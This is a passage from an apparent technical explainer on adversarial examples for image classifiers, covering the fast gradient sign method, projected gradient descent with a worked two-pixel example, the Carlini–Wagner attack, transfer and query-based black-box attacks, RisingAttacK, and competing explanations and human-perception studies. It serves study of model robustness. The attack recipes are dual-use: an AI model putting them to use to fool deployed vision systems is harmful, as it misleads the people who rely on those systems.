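Now suppose that each value still moves by 0.007, but a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down. As in the four-pixel example, the average shift is zero. Because the coin tosses are independent, the variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is

εm√n = 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03.

Random changes would typically move the cat photograph's score from −5 to between −5.03 and −4.97, leaving its confidence at 99.3%. The optimised perturbation changes each value by exactly as much but has about 388 (√n) times the effect. For random changes to have a typical effect of 5, each value would have to move by about 1.29, more than the whole range from black to white.

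The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives the relevant factor for noise drawn uniformly within an L∞ threshold as the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This factor equals √n when all the weights have the same absolute value and averages about 0.8√n when the weights point in a random direction. If the classifier uses only one pixel value, the factor is 1, and random noise does about as well as an optimised change because no other pixel values contribute effects that could cancel out.

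Franceschi and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much Gaussian noise it takes to change the label given by a linear classifier with two classes. For the label to change even 5% of the time, the noise's typical L2 norm must be at least 0.41√n times that of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For an image with n = 150,528 values, this is about 160 times. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already established the √n relation for linear classifiers and noise spread evenly over all directions.

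The relation also holds for deep networks, which are not linear, if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested this in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) with perturbations that were partly random and partly optimised. They picked k random directions in pixel space and searched for the smallest combination of them that changed the predicted class. If the boundary is flat, this perturbation should be √(n/k) times as large as the smallest one overall.

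The prediction was accurate on four networks, each tested on 1,000 images. When k was one hundredth of n, the predicted ratio was 10. The measured average was 10.4 for both VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet, 10.5 for LeNet on MNIST, and 11.0 for LeNet on CIFAR-10. For purely random noise, where k is 1, the predicted ratio on ImageNet is roughly 400. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate that case with a single photograph of a cauliflower. The random noise that made VGG-F label it "artichoke" was plainly visible, while the smallest optimised perturbation was not.

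Because of the square root, an attacker limited to 1% of the available directions needs a perturbation only about ten times as large as the smallest one, which may still be hard to see. In another demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues restricted the search to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random sizes and positions. The resulting faint text made a network label the photograph "pineapple", although the photograph looked unchanged.

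Experiments that add noise directly to images fit the theory. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to MNIST training digits, and one of their networks mislabelled only 5% of them. Optimised perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058, about a fifth as large, made the same network mislabel all the digits. When the researchers raised the noise's standard deviation to 1, the digits were hardly readable, but a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly.

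Random noise also does little to undo an optimised perturbation. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reports that MNIST and ImageNet networks kept labelling the original images correctly under considerable Gaussian noise. Noise added to an adversarial image had to be much stronger than the adversarial perturbation before the image reliably lost its wrong label, especially with OverFeat, the ImageNet network in the experiment.

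### The fast gradient sign method

In a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of the weights, because the loss behaves almost like a linear score near the original image. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

Here y is the correct label, ∇ₓ loss is the input gradient, and sign replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label by changing the image in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. Either version takes only one pass of backpropagation, while the search by Szegedy and colleagues required solving a series of optimisation problems for each image.

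The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with an ε of 0.007, the model classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person still plainly sees a panda.

Goodfellow and colleagues then applied the method to whole test sets.

| Data and classifier | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence in the wrong label |
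|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear classifier with softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST threshold is about 64 brightness levels, far larger than the one for the panda. The CIFAR-10 threshold applies to preprocessed pixel values.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the method gives the most damaging perturbation that the threshold allows, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a classifier that separates 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of those altered with an ε of 0.25. The perturbation is the pattern of plus and minus signs in the classifier's weights, which a person would not readily connect with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

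In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two maxout networks on MNIST digits with random noise. For one, the noise moved each pixel up or down by exactly ε; for the other, it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε. The first network mislabelled 86.2% of the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method and the second mislabelled 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Training on random noise gave almost no protection because the noise rarely came close to the perturbations that fool the network.

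### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient at the original image to choose the whole perturbation. In a deep network, that gradient may become inaccurate before the pixels have moved by the full ε. Carlini and Wagner describe a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues, who took several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to stay within the threshold. This produced better perturbations than a single step.

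The version known as projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues used to train their networks, repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y))].

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π replaces an image outside the allowed set with the nearest image inside it. For the L∞ norm, it adjusts each pixel value separately. A value more than ε from the original moves to the nearest value within ε of it, and a value outside the range from 0 to 1 moves to the nearer end of that range. For the L2 norm, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its norm is ε.

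A classifier with two pixels and two classes, A and B, shows the steps. Let the logit for B minus the logit for A be

10x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 × max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.6) − 10.6.

The original image has pixel values 0.60 and 0.95, and its correct label is A. With ε = 0.10, the first pixel may lie between 0.50 and 0.70. The second may lie between 0.85 and 1.00, because no value can exceed 1. The step size is 0.07. Raising the gap between the logits also raises the loss for label A, so the gradients of the gap and the loss have the same signs.

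| Stage | Gradient of the gap | Pixels before projection | Pixels after projection | Gap | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.60, 0.95 | −0.80 | A, 69.0% |
| Step 1 | 10, 4 | 0.67, 1.02 | 0.67, 1.00 | −0.25 | A, 56.2% |
| Step 2 | 5, −6 | 0.74, 0.93 | 0.70, 0.93 | 0.12 | B, 53.0% |

At the original image, both entries of the gradient are positive, so the first step brightens both pixels. The projection brings the second pixel back from 1.02 to 1.00. The expression inside the maximum is now positive, so the gradient changes to 5 and −6. The second step therefore brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. The projection brings the first pixel back from 0.74 to 0.70, and the classifier labels the resulting image B.

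A single step of the full 0.10, using only the original gradient, would have ended at 0.70 and 1.00, where the gap is −0.10 and the label is still A. A test with the fast gradient sign method alone would therefore have wrongly counted this image as robust at this threshold.

Projected gradient descent can also fail, because it may stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss even though a better perturbation exists elsewhere within the threshold. A common precaution is to run it from several random starting points within the threshold and keep the best result.

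### The Carlini–Wagner method

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem of finding the smallest perturbation. In its L2 form, their method minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ),

where f is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, but never less than −κ. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second term falls as the target's logit catches up with the others, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. When κ is 0, the method aims for a perturbation that only just reaches the target class, while a larger κ gives a more confident wrong label at the cost of a larger change. The program uses a form of binary search to find a small value of c that still produces the target label. It also writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts u instead of the pixel, so it needs no clipping.

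The search for a perturbation works much better when f uses logits instead of probabilities. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes. With a version based on the target's softmax probability, the search found a perturbation for only 55% of the images, while with the logit version it succeeded every time. A confident network gives the target a probability close to zero, and that probability barely moves when the pixels first change, so a search that relies on it has almost no gradient to follow. The usual training loss also succeeded every time, but its perturbations were larger, with a mean L2 norm of 4.35 compared with 3.47 for the logit version.

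Saving an image can erase very small perturbations, because ordinary image files store whole brightness levels and rounding can cancel changes of less than half a level. Carlini and Wagner round their images before counting a success and, where necessary, adjust individual pixels afterwards to restore the wrong label. In one extreme example, they fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet network from Google, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value.

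### Networks whose weights the attacker does not know

All these methods need the input gradient, and computing it by backpropagation requires the network's weights. An attacker without them can still compute a perturbation on a different network and hope that it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves of 30,000. They trained one network on the first half and altered test digits until it mislabelled all of them. They then ran the altered digits through two other networks.

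| Change to the test digits | Errors by the original network | Errors by a network with other layer sizes, same training half | Errors by a network with the same layer sizes, other training half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation found (average distortion 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same perturbation enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

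The three networks mislabelled about 2% of the unaltered test digits. Compared with that baseline, the smallest perturbations had little effect on the network trained on different data. Enlarging them had a much larger effect because of their direction, as random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The smallest perturbation that fools the first network only just moves the image across that network's boundary. If another network's boundary is slightly further away, the image stays on the correct side until the perturbation is enlarged.

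Perturbations also transferred between different kinds of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.1. The altered images fooled two networks, each with two hidden layers, in 35.9% and 27.3% of cases. They fooled a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, in only 9.8% of cases.

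In the linear example, a perturbation can transfer between two classifiers that are not very similar. Suppose a second classifier also has 150,528 weights of size 0.01, but only 60% of them have the same sign as the first classifier's. A perturbation made for the first classifier then pushes the second one's score in the intended direction at 60% of the values and in the opposite direction at 40%. The net shift is 20% of 10.5, or about 2.1, which is still nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise. Even 51% agreement would give a shift of 0.21. The dispute over what causes adversarial perturbations is partly about why separately trained networks would agree at all.

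An attacker who can send images to a network and read its labels can also train a substitute network to imitate the target, compute perturbations on the substitute and use them on the target. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work that did this. They also recommend a large κ for attacks that must transfer, because an image that one network misclassifies with high confidence is more likely to be misclassified by another. Enlarging the perturbation in the MNIST experiment has the same purpose.

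Other attacks need no substitute because they use the target's output scores, as the evolutionary searches for fooling images did. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBAᴷ*, present an attack of this kind that can target several of a classifier's top predictions at once. They say earlier score-based attacks often succeed too rarely and need too many queries, particularly when the perturbation must be small.

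### Undefended classifiers since 2025

Recent attacks can still change the labels of undefended ImageNet classifiers almost at will when the attacker has the weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) introduced RisingAttacK, an attack that controls a whole ranking of labels. An attacker might, for example, choose "car", "tree" and "table" as the first, second and third predictions for a photograph of a dog.

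The method applies the linear argument over and over. DeepFool, an earlier attack that Carlini and Wagner describe, treats the network as linear, computes a step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats the calculation from the new image. RisingAttacK does something similar for many logits at once:

1. Compute the input gradient of each logit that matters for the ranking, and stack these gradients as the rows of a matrix, called the Jacobian.
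2. Use a singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, to find the few directions in pixel space that affect the ranking.
3. Find the smallest combination of those directions that would put the logits in the required order if the network were linear.
4. Apply the change, clip the pixel values to the valid range, and start again from the new image.

The second step makes the problem manageable. For a ranking of 20 labels, the search has to choose only 100 numbers instead of 150,528.

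Paniagua and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks labelled correctly, with five random sets of target labels for each. The table gives the success rate after 60 rounds and the average L∞ norm of the successful perturbations, converted to brightness levels.

| Network | One chosen label | 20 labels in order | 30 labels in order |
|---|---|---|---|
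| ResNet-50 | 99.9%, 1.6 levels | 83.1%, 7.2 levels | 66.4%, 13.0 levels |
| DenseNet-121 | 100%, 2.2 levels | 98.1%, 11.9 levels | 40.7%, 26.8 levels |
| ViT-B | 93.9%, 1.5 levels | 98.6%, 9.2 levels | 95.3%, 22.3 levels |
| DEiT-B | 97.9%, 1.3 levels | 99.6%, 7.2 levels | 51.5%, 20.5 levels |

For one chosen label, the average perturbation is well below the usual threshold of 8 levels on all four networks, including the two vision transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-B. On ResNet-50, the average change to a pixel value is about 0.28 of a level. Saving an image as an ordinary file rounds pixel values to whole levels, which could erase much of the perturbation, so these success rates may not hold for images saved this way.

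The paper's claim that RisingAttacK consistently beats the previous best method, QuadAttacK, depends on a combined score that rewards small perturbations as well as success. QuadAttacK succeeded on 99.8% of attempts to set ViT-B's top five labels, while RisingAttacK succeeded on 57.1%. RisingAttacK still got the better combined score because its successful perturbations were less than half as large. QuadAttacK also succeeded more often when the target was a single label on ViT-B, where it almost never failed.

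NC State's press release, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, says that RisingAttacK is effective against "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems". The experiments cover four classifiers designed between 2015 and 2021, and the attacker had the weights of each. The experiments do not test the attack on commercial systems with private weights or on the strongest image models of 2025 and 2026.

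They also include no vision-language models. In principle, the same methods apply to such a model if its weights are public, because an attacker can compute how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen word in the answer. But the attack has to change a free-text answer, and a perturbation that works for one question may fail when the user words it differently. In the release, Wu says the team was still working out how effective RisingAttacK is against other AI systems, such as large language models. Freiberger and colleagues' results on BLIP and SigLIP show that models connecting images with text can be vulnerable, but those models scored captions, so the results don't measure how often a model errs when asked to name the object in a picture.

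## Competing explanations of why small perturbations suffice

Researchers can find a small perturbation that fools a classifier without knowing why one exists. They have proposed four main causes: the nearly linear arithmetic of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, fragile patterns in the training data, and the way networks pack many concepts into few dimensions. More than one of these explanations could be true, but some of their predictions conflict.

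### Excessive linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in a linear score, and that deep networks behave almost linearly near ordinary images because designers prefer parts that are easy to optimise, such as ReLU and maxout units. If both claims are true, one step along the sign of the input gradient should usually fool a network, and the wrong label should persist over a wide range of step sizes.

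The high success rates of the fast gradient sign method fit this account. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the attack direction by varying amounts, the logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, mislabelled 55.4% of digits altered with an ε of 0.25, but its mean confidence in the wrong labels was only 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the rival idea that each network has its own quirks, which averaging would cancel out. Averaging twelve maxout networks hardly helped. The error rate was 91.1% when perturbations were aimed at the whole group and 87.9% when they were aimed at one member.

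In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the second premise with an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line passes from one of a ReLU network's linear regions to the next. They drew one line from a test image to a copy altered by the fast gradient sign method, and another to a copy altered randomly by the same amount. Both lines passed through many regions, so the network was not linear around the image. On an ordinary MNIST network, the line towards the adversarial image had a median of 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of distance as the random line. The middle half of these ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the difference did not appear for every image.

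Neighbouring regions could still have similar slopes, which would make the network nearly linear in practice. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to the adversarial image. The average error was more than 250%, and they concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

Their results rule out the idea that an image and its adversarial copy normally share one linear region. But Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation requires only that moving in the attack direction keeps raising the loss, which is a weaker condition. A gradient can change by 250% and still meet it if most of the change is at right angles to the attack direction. The explanation is harder to reconcile with the finding that networks trained to resist perturbations had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines. If excessive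 linearity caused the weakness, robust networks should be less linear than ordinary ones.

The first premise holds, since it is simple arithmetic, but it does not explain the weakness by itself, because real differences between classes also add up across pixels. The earlier example was a linear classifier with 150,528 weights of size 0.01. If dog and cat photographs differed on average by 0.1 in every pixel value, always in the direction of the weight's sign, their average scores would differ by about 150. A perturbation of 0.007 per value shifts the score by only 10.5, so it would rarely change a label. A linear classifier is fragile when it relies on differences that are small at each pixel, and linearity does not explain why a network would rely on them.

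### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, suggested that the weakness follows from ordinary test error. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional surface and a classifier errs on a small share of them, then most inputs lie close to an error, wherever the errors are.

A sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions shows how small perturbations can be enough to cause errors. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever pole is chosen. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the points, all in a cap around one pole. In three dimensions, the cap starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 away from it. In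 500 dimensions, the cap starts at a height of only 0.10, and the distance is also about 0.10.

A theorem in geometry shows that, among regions of the same size, a spherical cap is the furthest from the sphere's points on average. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33. Doubling this limit requires a z of about 4.65, which corresponds to an error rate of less than two in a million.

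Gilmer and colleagues tested this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier had to decide which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million test points. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step so that the correct answer never changed. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions.

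The researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. On this dataset, a classifier can become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

High dimension does not make errors inevitable, however. One of the designs squares the values in its hidden layer, so its boundary between the spheres is an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes were too long or too short. These faults cancel out at a typical point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards one of the faulty axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another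 robust classifier for this task. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about 1.41r apart, so a cut-off on the distances between points can separate the two spheres.

The argument requires images to be spread evenly, and real images may not be. Points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, whereas MNIST digits vary far more in a few directions than in the rest. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST by cutting across the direction in which digits vary most. The region contains 1% of the digits, but digits are on average an L2 distance of 6.59 from it. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. Although the hypothetical region is not the error set of any actual classifier, it shows that an error rate near 1% does not require errors to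 be as close to MNIST digits as they are in practice.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the weakness to the data. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does so under the worst perturbation within the threshold.

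Suppose a feature averages +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats. If an allowed perturbation can shift it by 0.8, an attacker can push the averages to −0.3 for dogs and +0.3 for cats, so the feature indicates the wrong class. If a perturbation can shift it by only 0.1, the feature stays useful. Ordinary training rewards usefulness but not robustness, so a network learns both fragile and robust features. If attacks work by altering useful but fragile features, the perturbations should contain real information about the target class.

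Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, and use projected gradient descent to alter the photograph until the classifier gives it the target label.
3. Replace the photograph's correct label with the target label.
4. Train a new network on the altered images alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

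The L2 threshold for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, which is a typical change of about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel value. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In one version, the researchers chose each target label at random. In the other, every class took the label of the next class on the list, so all the cats became "deer". A person who learned from the second set would call every ordinary cat a deer and score 0% on the test.

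| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks must have learned something about the real classes from changes that people can hardly see.

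In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove fragile features from the data. To replace each training photograph, they took an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the photograph being replaced. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 threshold of 0.5, compared with robust accuracies of 0% for ordinary training on the original photographs and 70.9% for adversarial training. Changing only the images therefore produced some robustness.

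In August 2019, the online journal Distill published a set of replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces them. In one reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) offers another reason why the new networks did well. The attack may have added faint traces of the target class's robust features, and Goh attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to these traces. This objection is weaker when the images in each class are given the next class's label. Most of the robust features in each image still belong to the original class, so a network that relied on them would learn to mislabel ordinary photographs.

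The definition is also loose enough to count a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one as a single useful but fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues credit this possibility to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), but answer that such features could not have taught the new networks to classify ordinary photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool a network without using patterns in the data. They do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not become a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist. They claim that fragile features are enough to keep a network vulnerable unless training discourages their use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes perturbations that use patterns in the data from those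 that do not, and describes the second type, "adversarial bugs", as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

### Features that share directions inside a network

A layer with 512 outputs can represent more than 512 features if each feature is a direction in the layer's 512-dimensional space and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works well when few features are active at once, as with ordinary images, because the interference between them stays small. An attacker can instead activate many overlapping features together.

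Suppose an attacker can raise any feature by up to 0.1. Raising one feature directly increases the network's reading of it by 0.1. If 100 other features each overlap with it by 0.05, raising them all by 0.1 adds another 0.5. As in the linear explanation, many small effects add up, but here they come from overlapping features inside the network.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that the vulnerability of very small networks to adversarial perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, because other explanations don't require it.

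Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their small networks are trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When each feature is active less often, the networks store more features per dimension. Vulnerability, measured as the extra reconstruction error an attack causes, generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The effect also ran the other way, since adversarial training reduced that number. Because these networks reconstruct numbers and do not assign labels, the tests do not measure whether an attack changes a label.

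Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, where they could measure superposition only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a layer's outputs with a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, ordinary images activated an average of 126 features and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. But images altered by the fast gradient sign method activated only 128, so not every attack greatly increases the number of active features there.

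In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which the correct answer is known after any perturbation. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network passes the input through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer units than there are classes. Attacks on this network succeeded, and they changed the input in almost exactly the direction that the overlap between classes predicts. That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two logits with respect to the input.

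Their control experiment is more informative because it shows that linearity alone does not make a network vulnerable, at least on this small task. When the bottleneck had as many numbers as there were classes, the network gave each class its own direction. None of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example, because every perturbation that changed the network's label also changed the correct answer. This network was just as linear as the vulnerable ones.

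Stevinson and colleagues then put bottlenecks into vision transformers and measured how well the overlaps between classes in the final layer predict an attack's side effects on other classes. An attack that turned "truck" into "car", for instance, also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". The correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two numbers, but only 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 numbers to 0.34 with 100. Networks with the two-number bottleneck classified only 58.7% of images correctly.

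Superposition in the final layer therefore seems to matter most when compression is heavy. A penalty on large weights can cause similar compression without a bottleneck. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened this penalty on CIFAR-10, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

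### Transfer and fooling images

A full explanation should also cover why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, and why classifiers confidently label meaningless images.

| Explanation | Transfer between networks | Fooling images |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive linearity | Networks trained for the same task resemble the same linear classifier. | Linear scores keep growing far from the training data. |
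| High-dimensional geometry | No prediction, since two networks can make errors in different places. | No prediction, since the theorem covers only inputs like the training data. |
| Fragile features | Networks learn the same fragile features from similar data. | An image could contain fragile features without the object. |
| Superposition | Networks trained on similar data arrange their features similarly. | An image could activate features in combinations that photographs never produce. |

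For fragile features and superposition, the entries on fooling images are extrapolations, since the main papers on these explanations concentrate on altered images.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their account of transfer by altering MNIST digits to fool a deep maxout network and running two simpler classifiers on them. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both made an error, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. These results fit the idea that deep networks resemble linear classifiers, but fragile features could produce the same agreement, because all three classifiers learned from the same digits.

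Ilyas and colleagues found evidence linking transfer more closely to the data. They trained networks of five designs on the images they had perturbed using a ResNet-50 and relabelled with the next class. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same pattern, since they don't transfer and networks learn nothing useful from them.

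Superposition explains differences in transfer rates. On the synthetic task, Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs for different classes were correlated. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the inputs were correlated in a cycle, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Their vision transformers also arranged image classes similarly across random starts, which would help perturbations transfer.

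Linearity is the most developed explanation of fooling images because ReLU networks provably approach 100% confidence far from the data, though the proof does not cover transformers. In the spheres experiment, the network confidently classified some points more than 2 units from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere, whose radius is 1. The theorem about nearby errors does not explain this because it covers only points on the spheres.

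A result from Ilyas and colleagues suggests that fragile features may also help explain why noise images fool classifiers. They started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a photograph. The resulting images did not resemble the photographs, but a new network trained on them labelled 45.6% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Images that look meaningless to people can therefore contain information about real classes. But the researchers optimised these images to reproduce the network's responses to real photographs, so noise optimised only for high confidence may contain less of this information.

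### Where the predictions conflict

In the spheres experiment, robustness increases only when the error rate falls. But on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network that Ilyas and colleagues used made more errors on unaltered photographs than the ordinary one (9.2% against 4.8%) and had a robust accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. Geometry may limit how robust an image classifier can become, but it does not explain why ordinary training produces so much less robustness than adversarial training.

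The fragile-features and superposition explanations differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that fragility depends on the data and on which perturbations the threshold allows. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. They suggest, but did not test, that the perturbations activate overlapping mixtures of useful features, which the new network then learns.

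A direct test would keep the photographs the same, reduce superposition throughout the network, and check whether robust accuracy rises. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this in a real image classifier, and Stevinson and colleagues used bottlenecks that directly control only the representation just before the final layer.

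## What people see in noise images and perturbed images

The fragile-features explanation assumes that networks respond to patterns in images that people ignore. Two older claims depend on a similar assumption. One is that people cannot recognise a fooling image as the object in its label, and the other is that a perturbation within the threshold does not affect what people see. For years researchers based both claims mostly on their own impressions, but experiments with volunteers have since shown that both need qualifying.

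### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*) told people that a machine had given surprising answers about some pictures and asked them to guess the answers. Most of their eight experiments recruited 200 people online. In the first, each person saw 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' pattern images, one at a time, above two labels: AlexNet's label for that image and its label for another image in the set. People chose the label for that image 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they favoured it for 45 of the 48 images.

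Later experiments made the choice harder. One replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, so people had to decide, for example, whether a round golden blob was a bagel or a pretzel. Another offered all 48 labels at once. A third also offered 48 labels but asked "What is this?" without mentioning the machine. Agreement barely changed, so it did not depend on people trying to think like a machine.

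For static, Zhou and Firestone reversed the task. They showed people eight static images together, then a label such as "robin" with five photographs of robins, and asked which image matched best. People matched each of the eight images to its label more often than they would have by guessing, and they got better with practice. The researchers note that a small object-like shape is sometimes visible in these images on very close inspection, often near the centre.

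The remaining experiments used altered images, including digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed and photographs with a patch of noise in one corner. These changes are easy to see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the famous panda photograph, where the changes are tiny and cover the whole image.

### How strong the agreement was

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure doesn't show how often each person agreed. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average. A person with two or more matches therefore counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of the people with exactly one. Under this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would have counted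 as agreeing.

Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a person chose the machine's label. The table shows their averages next to the original measure.

| Images and task | Choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern images, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Pattern images, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
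| Pattern images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Pattern images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, match an image to a label | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
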